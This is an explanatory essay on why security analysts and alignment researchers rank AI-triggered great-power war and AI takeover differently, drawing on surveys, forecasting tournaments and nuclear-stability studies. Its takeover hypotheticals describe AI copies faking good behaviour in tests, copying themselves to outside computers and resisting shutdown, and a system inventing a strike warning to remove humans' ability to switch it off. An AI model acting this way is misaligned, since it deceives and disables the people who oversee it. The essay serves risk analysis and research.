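# Why security analysts and alignment researchers rank AI-triggered war and AI takeover differently

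## What is being ranked, and who is doing the ranking?

Governments and researchers have begun to ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help cause a disaster as bad as a nuclear war, or worse. Much of the discussion is about two possibilities. AI could make a war between major powers more likely or larger, or AI systems could permanently escape human control. Security analysts, who study war and nuclear weapons, tend to worry most about war, while alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, tend to worry most about loss of control.

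That contrast is a tendency with many exceptions, and testing it requires clear definitions. *AI-triggered war* means a war between major powers that would not have started, or would not have grown so large, without AI, and in which people still take the decisive actions. *AI takeover* means that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future.

### A war and a takeover

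The danger of war depends on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making sure the attacker would suffer for it. Between nuclear powers, this requires a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to allow a devastating reply. Governments run their arsenals through nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communication links, procedures and people that detect an attack, bring the decision to a leader and transmit the order. According to the AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), these systems have traditionally given leaders about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, cut that to under 10 minutes.

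Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a dispute over a blockade. One of them has an AI system that combines satellite images, radio traffic and shipping data, and the system reports with high confidence that the other side is dispersing its missile launchers for an attack. In fact, the launchers are on exercise. The president has ten minutes to decide, has seen the system get things right many times, and orders a strike. The other government retaliates, so people made both decisions to fire.

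In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) examine this kind of influence, which they call decision support, where the system supplies predictions or recommendations and humans make the final decision. They worry that leaders will defer to the system's output, especially if they mistake fluent software for something that reasons. They say explicitly that their concern is not AI that escapes human control.

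AI takeover starts from misalignment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines alignment as the challenge of getting AI systems to behave consistently with human intentions, values and constraints; a misaligned system departs from them. Developers train a modern system until it performs well rather than writing out its goals, and it may come to perform well for reasons they did not intend.

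Suppose a company uses thousands of copies of such a system to run its research and its data centres. The copies share a goal slightly different from the intended one, but they behave as intended in tests because engineers who saw the difference would retrain them. They copy themselves to outside computers, earn money and make themselves hard to do without. The engineers eventually notice and try repeatedly to switch them off, but fail. By this point people no longer control what happens next, even if nobody has died.

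Many writers would call this "loss of control", a broader and looser term. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because of competition or trust. It concentrates on power-seeking systems, arguing that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that behaves unpredictably. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

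Definitions of loss of control also differ on permanence. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 refers to systems "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", a definition that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces. Other definitions leave out the path to regaining control or emphasize oversight. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a range of definitions and finds no common one. Takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems permanently hold the control that people lost.

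### Accidents, misuse and structure

Lists of AI risks did not at first give war its own category. By the late 2010s, analysts commonly sorted these risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories covered only the last step in the chain of causes. A technology can do damage even when it works as designed and its users mean no harm. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war.

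They called this third kind of risk structural, because it arises when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. In their main example, AI helps one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, which gives the other state reason to fear that its second-strike deterrent would not survive an attack. In a crisis, even a purely defensive government would then feel pressure to escalate first. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if the fighting involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added that the plausibility of this scenario remained to be seen.

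One useful test from their argument is whether the danger would have gone away if one particular person had behaved better. It probably would have in the case of a terrorist with a drone, but replacing one general changes little when two governments each fear a first strike.

Structural pressures such as competition can also make the AI itself unsafe. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off, under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. By the same reasoning, a company that rushes out a misaligned system because a rival is close behind has a structural problem as well as a technical one. The structural category therefore includes some misalignment risks as well as war.

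Usage remained inconsistent afterwards. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin uses "misuse" for every catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, including war, and "accident" for takeover by a misaligned system. Alignment researchers have also disagreed about the terms. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarks that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests to him that no one in particular was at fault.

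It is easier to ask who takes the decisive actions. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did roughly this in their poll of researchers, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Their "war" category required that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI, and that its immediate cause was deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear weapons. They put misuse outside such a war in a separate category.

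An event counts as an AI-triggered war if humans take the decisive actions, unless an AI system provoked the war to gain power, in which case it counts as a takeover. In the blockade example, the president would see the same warning on screen whether the system had misread an exercise or invented the report. A misreading would make the result an AI-triggered war. The result would be a takeover if the system invented the report so that two governments would destroy each other's ability to switch it off, and the plan succeeded.

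Some cases are hard to classify under this rule. Erskine and Miller describe a second route to war, in which automated defences respond to each other, for example when underwater drones clash without orders from either government. No AI system is seeking power in that case, and if the governments then choose to escalate, the result counts as a war. A nuclear launch system that fired through a fault, with no human decision, would fit neither definition well. The AI Frontiers commentary considers that case very unlikely. It cites a US law that calls for a human in the loop, a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, and political leaders' reluctance to give up the most important decision of their lives.

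### Two groups with a busy border

*Security analysts* here are researchers and officials who work on war, deterrence, nuclear policy or defence. They are based in think tanks, university centres and government departments, and publish policy reports, journal articles and summaries of expert meetings. *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is typical. It announces a report by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and two colleagues on nuclear weapons and AI in the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable held that February, is also typical.

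*Alignment researchers* here means people who work on making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend, along with the governance researchers close to them. They work at AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes. They publish technical papers, tests of AI systems and research agendas, and argue at length on internet forums. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) illustrates their concerns by placing the assessment of loss-of-control risk alongside system evaluations and methods for verifying that a system works as specified.

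People who do not fear an AI takeover also contribute to work on AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes among its co-authors Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" and reject the view of it as a separate, highly autonomous species.

A fair number of people and bodies belong to both groups:

- Allan Dafoe studied reputation and honour as motives for war before he directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Remco Zwetsloot, his co-author in 2019, was affiliated with the same centre while he held a fellowship at Georgetown University and worked on international security.
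- The Institute for Security and Technology works on security, as its name suggests, yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) deals with AI systems that learn deception, conceal their reasoning and preserve their own goals.
- At Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, warned that fragile machine learning could fail in power plants and weapons platforms. That is a worry about unreliable systems rather than power-seeking ones, but the failure still begins in the machine.
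- Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) concluded an 18-month project on AI and global risk with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its warnings about advanced AI. More than 300 people attended the workshops.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also write from between the two fields. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, they criticize their own field, finding that, with a few exceptions, researchers of global catastrophe had paid little attention to how military uses of AI could cause one.

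### What "rank higher" can mean

Someone who ranks war above takeover may mean that war is more likely, that it would be worse if it happened, or that it deserves more effort now. People easily shift from one of these meanings to another, but each can produce a different ranking.

Martin rates the plausibility and severity of each scenario separately. He rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility. He rates decay, his term for the gradual weakening of society by badly used AI, as high in plausibility and moderate to low in severity. He presents these scores as first intuitions. He also calls war the biggest threat, but only among disasters caused by human decisions, since he left takeover out of the comparison.

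Ranking one outcome as worse than another requires a measure, and the measures in use differ widely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise in which specialists and generalist forecasters answered the same questions, defined a *catastrophe* as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, now over 800 million people, within five years. It defined *extinction* as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Maas and colleagues set a much lower threshold for a global catastrophe, at one million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. A war that killed 100 million people would far exceed their death threshold but fall short of the tournament's.

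An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) takes a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, who includes any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An AI takeover would be existential even if it killed no one. War is therefore likely to rank higher relative to takeover in a survey about deaths than in one about lost potential.

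Whether a danger deserves effort now also depends on how many people already work on it and how much additional work would achieve. The AI Frontiers commentary makes this kind of argument when it says that grant money follows the fear of AI launching missiles, while limits on hypersonic weapons would do more good. One could accept that argument, or the complaint about neglect from Maas and colleagues, and still think takeover is the greater danger overall.

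Some invented numbers show how the orders come apart.

| | Chance that it happens | Chance of existential catastrophe if it does | Share of the danger that a given budget removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-triggered war | 5% | 1 in 50 | one fifth |
| AI takeover | 2% | 1 in 2 | one hundredth |

War is more likely than takeover, but takeover would be worse and accounts for ten times as much existential risk (1% against 0.1%). Spending the budget against war removes 0.02 percentage points of existential risk, twice as much as spending it against takeover, which removes 0.01. If the takeover entry in the last column were three hundredths instead of one hundredth, the budget would be better spent against takeover.

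## Do the two groups' own numbers put the dangers in a different order?

In their own estimates, alignment researchers rank AI takeover above AI-triggered war, at least among disasters bad enough to be existential. There is no matching figure for security analysts. Researchers have asked nuclear experts how likely a nuclear war is, but nobody seems to have asked them to compare a war triggered by AI with a takeover. The closest thing to a shared test is a 2022 forecasting tournament that included specialists on both subjects, where the order of the two dangers depends on the number of deaths specified in the question.

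### How alignment researchers divided the risk

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, received 75 replies and published the results in 2021. They invited researchers from both technical groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and policy centres, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

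Respondents did not say how likely a disaster was. They assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible explanations. Each answer is therefore a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Three of the explanations were kinds of takeover:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
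- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once capable enough, the systems fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the things people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.

The remaining options were AI-triggered war, misuse outside such a war, and "other scenarios".

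Respondents rated war about as likely as each of the other named scenarios. The median answer, meaning the middle one when all the answers are sorted by size, was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". But when Clarke and his colleagues added up each respondent's answers for the three takeover scenarios, the median total was 50%.

Both results can hold because the medians for separate scenarios need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three respondents all give takeover 50% in total, but each puts 40% on a different one of the three scenarios and 5% on each of the other two. The median for each scenario is then 5%, and the three medians add up to 15%, even though everyone put takeover at 50%. Something like this happened in the survey, where people who expected AI systems to take over disagreed about how.

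Averages can be added together, and they support the same conclusion. The mean for each named scenario was between 15% and 18%, so the three takeover scenarios together averaged about half the total, roughly three times the share of war.

That ratio probably overstates takeover slightly, because takeover had three places on the list and war had one, and people who divide a fixed total tend to give something to every option. The third takeover scenario also only loosely counts as takeover, since humanity loses only some of its influence and an AI system need not have seized anything.

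A bigger limitation is that the question covered only existential catastrophes, which excludes any war from which humanity would recover. A respondent could think a disastrous war much more likely than a takeover and still give takeover the larger share of this total.

The definition of the total also caused some confusion. After publication, a reader pointed out that it seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if it had been built in time. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clearer. The war option required AI to have contributed to the catastrophe, so a respondent who thought of this case would presumably have put it under "other scenarios".

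The respondents disagreed a great deal. Every scenario, including war, received a probability of 70% or more from at least one person, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the sample had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, that distance would have been about 28 points. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 (as certain as one can be about a fair die).

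Sixty-nine percent of respondents said that since entering the field they had lowered their probability for the best-known takeover scenario, the single dominant system. Clarke and his colleagues warned against reading too much into this, because someone might lower that figure just because they think another disaster would come first.

So the survey supports the usual description of alignment researchers as a group, but it is a poor guide to any individual's views. It is also six years old.

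Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose earlier writing supplied two of the three takeover scenarios, published his own estimates in *My views on "doom"* (2023). He gave a 22% chance that AI systems eventually take over. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, attributing 11 points of that to takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.

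Christiano therefore ranked takeover only slightly ahead of everything else combined by number of deaths. Takeover leads by much more when ranked by control over the future, because on his figures about half of all takeovers would leave most people alive. He added that his numbers vary from day to day by more than the two-point gap between 11 and 9.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons and other fields relevant to global catastrophe.

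Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they read each other's arguments and could revise their numbers. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive written reasoning. They could not reward accuracy about 2100 in the usual way, because nobody will know the answers for decades. For forecasts about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicts the answers of the other experts and superforecasters and earns more for coming close.

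Tournament participants forecast the risk of both catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). The table gives the median final forecasts for nuclear weapons alongside those for AI, which Hadshar summarised with the Institute. "Specialists" means nuclear specialists in the nuclear rows and AI specialists in the AI rows.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
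|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe, superforecasters** | | | |
| Nuclear | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| **Catastrophe, specialists** | | | |
| Nuclear | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **Extinction, superforecasters** | | | |
| Nuclear | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| **Extinction, specialists** | | | |
| Nuclear | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
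| AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The specialists' estimates were higher for AI (12%, from about 30 AI specialists) than for nuclear weapons (8%, from 13 nuclear specialists). Because these estimates come from different groups, they show how worried each group was about its own subject but not how either group ranked the two dangers.

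To rank the dangers, we would want to know what each kind of specialist thought of the other's field, but only half of this is available. The Institute reports a separate nuclear median for 45 experts in other fields, excluding those who study existential risk in general. Their median probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8%, the same as the nuclear specialists'. Given how many AI specialists took part, they probably made up most of these 45. If so, people who worked on AI were about as worried about nuclear catastrophe as people who worked on nuclear weapons, although the 45 thought nuclear extinction less likely (0.19% against 0.55%).

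Hadshar gives AI forecasts only for superforecasters and AI specialists, so her summary does not show how the nuclear specialists rated AI. Their forecast would be the most useful number for this dispute, even from 13 people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, which also counts against the idea of two opposed camps. The 15 general existential-risk experts fit this pattern, putting nuclear catastrophe at 7.24% and nuclear extinction at 0.7%, both close to the nuclear specialists' estimates.

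Some people seem to see the world as fragile and others as robust, and this may affect their estimates more than their field does. Someone who fears both dangers can still rank one above the other. But security analysts who call takeover far-fetched and alignment researchers who call nuclear war survivable are less typical of their fields than one might expect.

The experts were an unusual sample, however. About 42% of them said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. That movement has put a lot of money and attention into existential risk. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, as did 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Nuclear specialists who spend months of their spare time debating human extinction are probably not typical of people who work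 on deterrence.

### Why the order reverses

The superforecasters ranked the two dangers differently for catastrophe and for extinction. Their median forecasts made a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI by then about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

This is consistent, because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Dividing their median extinction forecast by their median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of extinction in about 1 of every 54 nuclear catastrophes and 1 of every 6 AI catastrophes. The same calculation for the specialists gives about 1 in 15 for nuclear and 1 in 4 for AI.

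The teams' written arguments may explain why. On nuclear weapons, forecasters noted that a great-power war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live in places nobody would target, such as the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. To kill those people too, a war would have to cause a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Forecasters disagreed sharply about the nuclear winter models, which nobody has been able to test. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

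Some teams made a similar objection about AI, that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places. Others replied that it might act first to prevent humans from shutting it down, or use up resources that people need to live. A government that has won or lost a nuclear war has no reason to bomb an island of fishermen, but an AI system that regarded any surviving humans as a threat would have a reason to kill them.

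People can agree on every probability and still rank the dangers differently. A defence official and an alignment researcher might both accept the superforecasters' medians. The official would put nuclear weapons first because the job is to prevent wars that could kill hundreds of millions of people, while the researcher would put AI first because they care most about whether humanity survives. More evidence about missiles or neural networks would not settle their argument, because they disagree about how much worse extinction is than a disaster that leaves most people alive.

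Ranking the dangers only by the number of people killed gives yet another answer. On the superforecasters' medians, nuclear weapons rank first if a catastrophe short of extinction kills, on average, more than about 14% of humanity, and AI ranks first if it kills less. The 14% is only approximate, because the calculation treats medians as averages and assumes that AI and nuclear catastrophes are equally deadly. But it is so close to the 10% threshold that the two dangers are roughly level on this measure.

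The order also depends on the date. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were fifty times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and ten times as likely to cause extinction. Their extinction forecasts did not put AI ahead until the 2050 question. Even the specialists, each rating their own field, thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2030 (1% against 0.35%), but less likely by 2050. In 2022, someone planning a few years ahead therefore had good reason to put nuclear war first, whether they were concerned with catastrophe or extinction.

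These forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters' numbers for AI were low partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive soon. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. The median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. Among the AI specialists who replied, the same assumption raised the median from 2% to 6%.

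Nobody asked the same follow-up question about catastrophe. The superforecasters' catastrophe figure for AI would only have to double to pass their figure for nuclear weapons. If the assumption affected it even half as strongly as it affected the extinction figure, AI would rank above nuclear weapons at both thresholds, and the reversal would disappear. A superforecaster who has since come to expect such systems within a decade or two might well rank the dangers differently.

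It is hard to know how much to trust any of the extinction figures. In the data the Institute released, individual superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 range over about eleven orders of magnitude, excluding those who answered zero. The way a question is asked can also change the result. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds (such as "1 in 1,000") rather than percentages, and gave them examples of very unlikely events, their median estimate fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the Institute guessed that the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but nobody had tested it. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, also acknowledges that forecasters do not yet know how to elicit very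 low probabilities.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every kind of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on that measure, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. That is barely above the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave to nuclear extinction, but the comparison understates the gap, because the top fifth presumably gave a lower figure for nuclear extinction too.

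Still, the order for extinction agrees with older estimates. Hadshar's comparison includes Toby Ord, who put existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. In a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI and 1% from nuclear wars. The respondents also put the chance that such an AI would kill a billion people at 5%, so they thought an AI able to do that would probably kill everyone. Ord, the 2008 respondents and both groups in the tournament all rated AI as five to a hundred times more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction over the long run. Superforecasters and AI specialists disagreed more about AI, however. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than five for AI catastrophe but only by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe, a pattern that the Forecasting Research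 Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* later tried to explain.

Discussion did little to close these gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that after four months neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. Their forecasting accuracy since then does not show which group to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

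The participants also said how they would divide extra resources among several risks, first $10,000 and then the time of 100 additional researchers. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share each time, although the superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe more likely. The organisers then asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters answered this question by putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear risk should get more money in total.

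So the same people could rank nuclear weapons first for catastrophe and for the whole budget, but AI first for extinction and for the next $10,000.

### How much of the nuclear risk is due to AI?

The tournament's nuclear questions covered any use of nuclear weapons, including use by terrorists, whatever the cause, and none was specifically about AI-triggered war. The forecasters' discussions centred on dangers that could arise without AI. They most often mentioned Russia using a nuclear weapon after a defeat in Ukraine, or in response to a threat to Vladimir Putin's hold on power.

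Only the part of the nuclear risk that would not exist without AI belongs in a ranking of AI dangers, and the tournament did not measure that part. On the superforecasters' median estimates for catastrophe, AI would have to account for more than half of all nuclear risk between 2022 and 2100 for AI-triggered nuclear war to outrank the whole of the AI row. For the period to 2030, it would have to account for only one fiftieth.

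By the specialists' figures, AI-triggered nuclear war could not rank first by 2100 even if AI caused every nuclear catastrophe, because the AI specialists put the risk from AI at 12% and the nuclear specialists put the risk from all nuclear causes at 8%. It could rank first by 2030 if AI accounted for a little over a third of the nuclear risk. A security analyst who thinks AI is quickly weakening deterrence would probably find it easy to accept that AI accounts for one fiftieth of the nuclear risk, but rather hard to accept that it accounts for more than half. The case for ranking AI-triggered war first is therefore much stronger over ten years than over eighty.

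The AI row has the opposite problem, because it includes more than takeover. Teams listed several ways AI might kill a tenth of humanity, including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and a fight between AI systems over resources in which humans die as bystanders. A forecaster might have counted a war that began after an AI system gave a false warning in the AI estimate, the nuclear estimate or both. A great-power war could pass the 10% threshold through biological weapons and not appear in the nuclear rows.

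The superforecasters' figures of 4% for nuclear and 2.13% for AI therefore don't show that they thought AI-triggered war was more likely than takeover. They may well have thought it less likely, if they believed that most nuclear danger was unrelated to AI.

### A larger sample of nuclear experts

Thirteen nuclear specialists are too few to represent a profession. The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. According to its summary, *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, the experts' combined estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

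This is the best available sample of what security analysts believe about nuclear war, but it doesn't measure how they rank that danger against takeover. Participants thought tension between NATO and Russia was the hotspot most likely to lead to a nuclear exchange. They most favoured better crisis communication and failsafe reviews, in which governments check their arsenals' safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. The summary doesn't mention AI, so we can't tell from the 5% whether respondents thought AI was a large part of the danger or no part of it.

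The 5% also cannot be compared directly with the tournament's figures, because this later survey defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10 million people, whereas the tournament's threshold was about 800 million. Far more wars would pass the lower threshold, so the later estimates ought to be much higher. But the experts' estimate of 5% by 2045 was only a little higher than the 3.4% by 2050 that nuclear specialists gave in the tournament.

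The superforecasters' figures are even stranger. In the tournament, they gave a 1.83% chance to a nuclear catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2050. In the later survey, superforecasters gave a 1% chance to one that kills 10 million by 2045, although any catastrophe that killed 800 million by then would also count. The five extra years are unlikely to explain the difference. The two surveys involved different groups at different times, and some forecasters may have become more optimistic, but people seem to respond more to the word "catastrophe" than to the number of deaths in its definition.

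That is a reason to compare groups cautiously. The AI specialists' 12% and the nuclear specialists' 8% came from different people, and the gap between them is no larger than the inconsistency between these two samples of superforecasters. The superforecasters' 4% and 2.13% give a somewhat more trustworthy ranking, because the same people gave both answers in the same tournament. The reversal of their ranking for extinction has the same advantage, but it involves much smaller probabilities, which people estimate badly.

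Surveys of AI researchers can combine the two dangers in one figure. In 2022, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers how likely various outcomes would be once machines could outperform humans at every task. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. Respondents could have given that answer whether they feared a war started by AI or AI systems seizing power.

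## How do security analysts get from AI to a great-power war?

In the usual argument about AI-triggered war, AI changes what leaders know, what they fear and how long they have to think, until one of them chooses a war they would otherwise have avoided. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, makes this case in the AI Frontiers commentary of June 2026. He thinks AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, but will not start one itself any time soon.

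The nuclear part of the argument goes back to three workshops held in May and June 2017 by RAND, a US research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reported the results. *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) then summarised the main point, which was that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a nuclear weapon.

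Singer is confident that governments will keep the launch decision, partly because of what militaries want from AI. They want help finding and hitting moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, when US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Nuclear plans mostly cover large targets that planners chose long ago, so AI has less to offer. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The Cold War also offers some support for his view. According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders considered a "Dead Hand" system that would launch surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the leadership, but they seem to have settled for a version that left the decision to field commanders.

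Policy on the rest of the nuclear command system is less settled. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the Pentagon appears to have no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications, according to Futurism. A senior official replied that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons. Both statements can be true, since a human can make the final decision using information that AI has selected.

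### Fear of losing the race

In one route to war, political leaders come to believe that AI will determine the balance of power and that even a small lead will be decisive. A government that sees its rival pulling ahead fears it may never catch up. It attacks because it prefers a war now, which it might win or at least survive, to permanent domination later. Political scientists call this preventive war. The leading government may also be tempted to attack if it thinks its lead would let it win with few losses.

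Singer explains why AI might be worse in this respect than earlier weapons. Those weapons were useful even to the side that had fewer of them. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet its fleet still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. But leaders seem to think that second place in AI would be worth nothing, so they treat each advance by a rival as a potential catastrophe. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that exceeded American expectations, US commentators immediately called it a "Sputnik moment".

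A rival's AI is also hard to assess. During the Cold War, Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", and both turned out to be imaginary, even though analysts can photograph bombers and missiles. A rival's data centres are visible, but nobody can tell from outside what its models would do in a battle.

That uncertainty could also prevent a war. A government that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is may wait rather than start a war over a guess. A state that is losing the AI race also still has its nuclear weapons, and attacking it remains suicidal unless the leading state can destroy or block them. The fear of permanent defeat is therefore much more convincing if AI also threatens nuclear forces.

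Some analysts doubt that there is much of a race. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget and that the real contest is over which armed forces can adopt it well. That is a fair objection to the phrase "arms race", although the figure excludes private companies' spending. It is a weaker objection to Singer's argument, which depends on what leaders believe they are losing.

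### Nuclear forces that a rival might find

Russia and China rely heavily on missiles carried by road or rail, because an enemy cannot easily destroy launchers it can't find. AI could help find them by combining data from many sensors and spotting them in images. That would create the pressure to strike first that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, and the government that felt threatened would be the one deciding to fire.

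Even after an attacker finds a launcher, the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model of this problem. Even with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover one launcher. One or two accurate cruise missiles launched from nearby would be enough. From very close range, with flight times of a few minutes, even non-nuclear weapons might work, and a threat to use those is more credible. The model came from unpublished work, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions.

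On these figures, AI would make the launchers vulnerable only if the attacker also moved weapons close to the other side's territory, and its chance to strike would last only minutes. The other side would see those weapons arriving and might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. To prevent this, Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement to keep such weapons a certain distance away, which would work even if no one could verify anything about the AI.

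Geist and Lohn also argue that a tracking system can be dangerous even if it doesn't work, as long as an adversary believes it might. Although no AI could yet find its mobile missiles, Russia was already reinvesting in large missiles in fixed silos, and they attribute this partly to fears about American technology. Missiles in silos would probably not survive a first strike, so leaders would be under pressure to launch them while an attack is still on its way. Once the missiles are built, the change is hard to reverse, whether or not the fear was justified.

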